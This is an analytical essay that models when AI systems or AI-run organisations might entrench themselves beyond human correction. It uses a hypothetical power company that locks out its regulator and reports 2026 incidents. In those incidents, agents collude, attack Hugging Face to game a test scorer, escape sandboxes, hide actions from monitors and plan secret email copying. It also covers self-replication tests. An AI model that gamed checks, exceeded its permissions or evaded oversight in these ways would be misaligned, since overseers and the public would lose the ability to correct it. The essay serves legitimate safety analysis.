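People can no longer threaten to leave if the systems collude, if one of them becomes far stronger than the rest, or if moving is impossible. Thompson argues that even then a patient system would not take everything, because people who expect to lose all they make will make less. It would do better to "tax" them, leaving enough to keep them productive, as a secure dictator might. The condition has the same form as before, but T is now the tax and s is what the system could take from people who had stopped producing much. Without the option of leaving, people can keep the tax down only by producing less.

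This conclusion depends on people remaining worth more to the system as producers than the resources they use. Thompson defends this assumption by comparative advantage. Even if the system could do every job better than people, its time might be more valuable on some jobs than on others, which would leave the rest to people. But people also need land, energy and food. Suppose the system could take all of these, run its own mines and earn 6 per period afterwards, compared with a tax of 4. With S = 10, seizing everything beats taxing at every δ, because the system would also earn more in every later period. Thompson considers a system that needs nothing from people, and suggests that they could pay it to limit the harm it does them. They would need to have something of value to the system, and some assurance that the system wouldn't just take it.

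His condition also omits the system's option to eliminate the rivals people could leave for. Suppose the system can attack its rivals, earning nothing in the period of the attack. With probability 0.6 it wins and can tax people who have nowhere to go, which earns it 7 per period. Otherwise it loses customers to the surviving rivals and earns 1 per period. Its expected later payoff is 4.6 per period, while skimming earns 4, so it attacks if 4.6δ > 4, or δ above about 0.87. The system therefore goes on skimming only if δ is between 2/3 and about 0.87. It steals from people if δ is lower and attacks its rivals if δ is higher.

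The upper limit rises if an attack is less likely to succeed or if a monopoly's payoff is lower. At p = 0.5, the expected later payoff falls to 4, and even a very patient system is no better off attacking. In Thompson's model, rivals are equally strong and their strength doesn't change. If it did change, patient rivals might fight until only one was left, like Wiseman's firms, and people would lose their exit even though no system had stolen from them.

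## AI-run organisations that could entrench themselves

Thompson's zinc-buying system depends on people mainly as producers. A company or public agency in which AI systems make most of the decisions would also need a licence, customers, a bank account and a regulator's approval, so several parties could punish it for breaking an agreement. It would be entrenched if none of them could still correct it, replace its management or take back what it had gained.

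An AI-run organisation that entrenches itself could shut out its own owners, among others. The payoffs c, d, v and w therefore stand for whatever the AI systems' decisions aim at. That may be profit, because the owners asked for it, even if they never receive the money.

In an organisation staffed by people, a drastic breach needs employees who will go along with it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes this point about police forces and armies, whose members can refuse orders. Suppose a breach needs the help of twenty employees, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing and reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty go along is about 12 per cent. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all make the same decision, so the entrenchment probability p would depend heavily on how that model behaves.

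### What could make a breach permanent

An organisation might control infrastructure that nobody else can operate. Suppose an AI-run company manages a city's water network, and the last engineers who understood the network have retired. The city may still have the right to cancel the contract, but doing so would cut off its own water. The threat to cancel is therefore no longer credible, and the company's payoff under punishment, v, rises. Once v reaches c, the payoff from cooperating, the company can break its agreements for a quick gain without locking anyone out, because punishment would leave it no worse off. The city can keep v low by paying for a trained crew and maintaining working manual valves, although the crew would have little to do on most days.

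Replacing the overseers mainly raises p, the probability that a breach stands. Inspectors are less likely to reverse a breach if they owe their jobs to the organisation or are AI systems that it supplies. A court or legislature outside the organisation's control could still appoint new inspectors if it found out in time.

Copies that could not be recalled would raise v, because part of the system would survive a failed attempt and might be able to try again. But software on a stolen server has no licence, no customers and no legal claim to the company's money. Banks and courts could refuse to deal with it, so the organisation might end even if the software kept running.

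Finally, an organisation could change the rules by which others judge it. If an AI-run lender secured a law legalising its misconduct, it could keep its gains openly. This would raise the entrenched payoff w. It would also raise v, because regulators could no longer fine the lender for that misconduct. A later legislature could repeal the law, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that laws drafted and interpreted by AI systems could become too complex for people to understand, which would make it harder to know what to repeal.

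### A hypothetical power company

In this hypothetical case, with invented numbers, an AI-run company operates a region's electricity grid and has kept its agreements for eight years. It earns £10 million a month (c = 10) and discounts the future by about 1 per cent a month (δ = 0.99), so continuing to do honest business has a present value of £1,000 million.

The company could save £4 million this month by skipping maintenance, which makes d = 14. If the regulator finds out, fines and the loss of large customers permanently reduce its profit to £4 million a month (v = 4). The breach is then worth an average of 0.01 × 14 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.1 a month, far less than 10. Skipping maintenance would be slightly worse than doing it even if the regulator had only a 1 per cent chance of finding out, so ordinary penalties work very well on a patient company.

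Then the company replaces its control software, and for one night it could change every access code. If that worked, neither the regulator nor the shareholders could get back into the system, and the company could set its own prices and earn £30 million a month (w = 30). If it failed, the company would lose its licence and earn nothing (v = 0). It earns its usual £10 million in the month of the attempt either way. The condition for cooperation becomes

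10 ≥ 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 30p,

which holds only if p is at most 1/3. With these numbers the limit is the same at every δ, so making the company more or less patient would change nothing.

At p = 0.5, the attempt is worth £1,495 million, which is £495 million more than honest business. The regulator could threaten a fine, but could collect it only if the attempt failed. To deter the company, the fine would have to be £1,000 million, as much as the honest business is worth, and the company would owe it just after losing its licence. At p = 0.8, the fine would have to be £7,000 million. The threat of losing customers is no better a deterrent, because after a successful lockout they have no other grid to use. The eight good years offer little reassurance, because a breach would not have been profitable on any earlier night.

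A faster way of regaining control would do more to deter an attempt than a larger fine. Suppose engineers can eventually restore the old system, after which the company earns nothing. The table gives the total value of an attempt in millions of pounds. Honest business is worth £1,000 million.

| How long a successful lockout lasts | Certain to succeed | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 184 | 97 |
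| 3 years | 912 | 461 |
| 5 years | 1,355 | 682 |
| 10 years | 2,091 | 1,050 |
| Forever | 2,980 | 1,495 |

If engineers could restore control within three years, the company would not attempt a lockout even if success were certain. This assumes that the company could not use those years to make the lockout permanent, and that the government would not grant it an amnesty to prevent a blackout. Both assumptions are more plausible if restoring control takes six months than if it takes three years.

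### Breaches by AI agents in 2026

AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks on several occasions in 2026. In the best documented case, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test in July. Each agent had to work alone to break into a piece of test software and bring back a string of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible to complete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI. They found that agents with impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat and had discovered one another through a shared software repository.

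About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. They could already produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. This is some evidence that copies of a few models may join a breach in large numbers, where human employees might have refused.

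OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, makes the stronger claim that they took control of a large part of OpenAI. METR's investigators did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, so their findings do not show how extensive it was.

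People did regain control, but slowly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The hypothetical power company needed only one night, so a six-day delay would have given it more than enough time.

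In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its new defences. The agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the internet through flaws that the company then repaired. OpenAI says they found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

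By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

### Why the incidents do not measure p

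None of these breaches entrenched an AI system, because people could still stop the agents, repair the systems and change how they trained the next models. The cases show that breaches occur, but they do not establish p, the chance that a breach leads to entrenchment. The July agents were apparently trying to pass a test rather than to entrench themselves.

Counting the failures would not give p either. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar incident there. In 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. Even if all ten runs had been attempts at entrenchment, ten failures would be weak evidence about p. If p were 26 per cent, ten attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. Any such count would also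 miss successful attempts that nobody noticed.

The agents in OpenAI's July test also ran under unusual conditions, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. Outside reviewers have reason to be cautious about such claims. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

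Newer models do not seem less inclined to commit breaches. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. All the actions were simulated, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block them. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of its report, METR had concluded in May that models inside AI companies could run small "rogue deployments", meaning unauthorised operations in pursuit of their own goals. Such small operations are still far from being impossible to shut down.

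In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last. It would be the last if people could not reverse the next large breach, but the July incident does not establish how likely that is.

People may also blame AI for failures it did not cause. When outages hit several American companies and the aviation authority in November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary said a contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to causes such as a router installation and a software bug. If regulators punished AI-run organisations for such accidents, those organisations would gain less from keeping agreements, and c would fall.

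### Whether AI systems can copy themselves beyond recall

An AI system would need several abilities beyond escaping from a test to survive outside its owner's control. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from AISI, divides the problem into obtaining money and computers, stealing the files that contain the model, installing a copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running. The five models in the original study could do many of the separate parts but were not a credible threat.

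Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The tests use simplified, controlled settings. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports that the best models were good at obtaining computers and money but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. Keeping access matters most for entrenchment, since a copy that survives for a day changes v very little. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to, and it had seen no evidence of a model attempting this spontaneously.

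None of AISI's posts up to late October 2026 is devoted to newer self-replication results, but its cybersecurity tests show rapid progress. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through a simulated company network that took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders. Better hacking makes it easier to get into a machine, but a copy must also stay there after somebody starts looking for it.

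Experts disagree about how close the danger is. Researchers at Palisade, an AI safety group, got several models to copy themselves in tests, and the group's director told The Guardian that a rogue AI might soon be impossible to shut down. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the models to have less success on a real company's network. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that large models occupy hundreds of gigabytes and that copying them would probably create suspicious traffic.

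Anthropic's tests in October 2026 weaken the objection about size. They covered small models that could spread through badly secured devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens, where there is no central off switch. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out steps of the replication process but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests (The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, 2026). Anthropic warned that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

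Even so, a model small enough to hide in a television box probably couldn't run a power company. A model that could would need large computers, which someone owns and must pay to power. Copies are therefore more likely to remain as a nuisance after a failed attempt (a higher v) than to preserve the organisation's full gains (w). This gap will narrow if small models keep improving, or if a large model can rent computers under a false identity.

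### Losing influence without a breach

An organisation could also become impossible to correct even if it never broke an agreement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of steps that each seem reasonable. No AI system would need to plan this or seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the ways people now influence large institutions. Some are deliberate, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Others follow from the fact that institutions need people. Companies have had to pay workers, who could spend the money as they wanted, and labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century. Governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need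 their citizens less and often respond to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect that other states would become more like these if AI systems did most of the work.

The condition for cooperation treats p and w as fixed, but here they change from one period to the next. The hypothetical power company cooperates only while p is at most 1/3. If p starts at 5 per cent and rises by 3 percentage points each time the regulator approves a sensible cost saving, such as closing a manual control room or not replacing a retired engineer, it reaches 32 per cent after nine steps, and keeping its agreements is still in the company's interest. The tenth step raises p to 35 per cent, and the condition fails. If w also rises by £1 million a month with each step, because customers come to depend on the company more, the condition fails at the eighth step.

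Nobody has broken a rule by then, so there has been nothing to punish. A regulator that asked only whether each step was dangerous on its own would approve all ten. It would instead have to track the total and stop approving steps while the condition still held. It would also need the power to refuse a step that saved everybody money.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that needs no final betrayal, because the permitted steps do the damage themselves. Suppose there are 100 companies, and each can gain 1 per period by replacing its staff with AI. Each replacement also weakens people's influence over the government, which means a loss of 0.05 for the owners of every company. A company that automates therefore gains 0.95 from its own decision, but if all 100 do so, each gains 1 and loses 5. The grim trigger does not help, because a company that retaliated by automating too would add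 to the harm. People could use taxes or laws instead, but these become weaker as people lose influence.

Using one institution to protect people from another may also increase the danger. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to citizens, the payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the change as it happens, using measures such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

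### How long entrenchment could last

Oppressive governments and harmful institutions have lasted a long time, but they needed people to run them and tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit, so they expect the loss of human influence to be effectively irreversible.

Suppose the power company's lockout is certain to succeed, but each month there is a fixed probability that something ends it, such as a mutiny among its technicians or a successful government raid. If that probability is slightly above 2 per cent, the company does better to remain honest. Lowering it to 1 per cent would make the lockout worth about £1,500 million, 50 per cent more than honest business. AI could have this effect by replacing the technicians who might mutiny, even if it did nothing to improve the original attempt.

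Sceptics can reply that AI-run organisations would still depend on people, rivals and states. These organisations need electricity, replacement parts and buildings, and much of their property consists of legal claims that only courts can enforce. A government could freeze the power company's accounts without having its access codes. People also remain responsible for now. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, the security executive Evgeny Zaretskov points out that the company using an agent chose the system and decided how much authority to give it. Managers who expect to answer for a breach have a reason to keep a way of stopping the agent.

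This reply is convincing for organisations like those of 2026. OpenAI could halt training because its staff still controlled the computers. The reply is less convincing as a prediction, because Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode organisations' dependence on people. A rival could take customers from a company that misbehaves, but also from one that pays for human overseers it seldom needs. Competition therefore makes it harder for one company to entrench itself, but it also pushes every company to give up the staff who could take back control.

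The power company and the government can also depend on each other. The company needs the government's courts and banks, but it might survive for weeks with its accounts frozen. In winter, the government needs electricity within hours. A government with its own engineers and spare equipment could wait longer than the company. Without them, it might have to accept the company's terms even though the company still depended on it.
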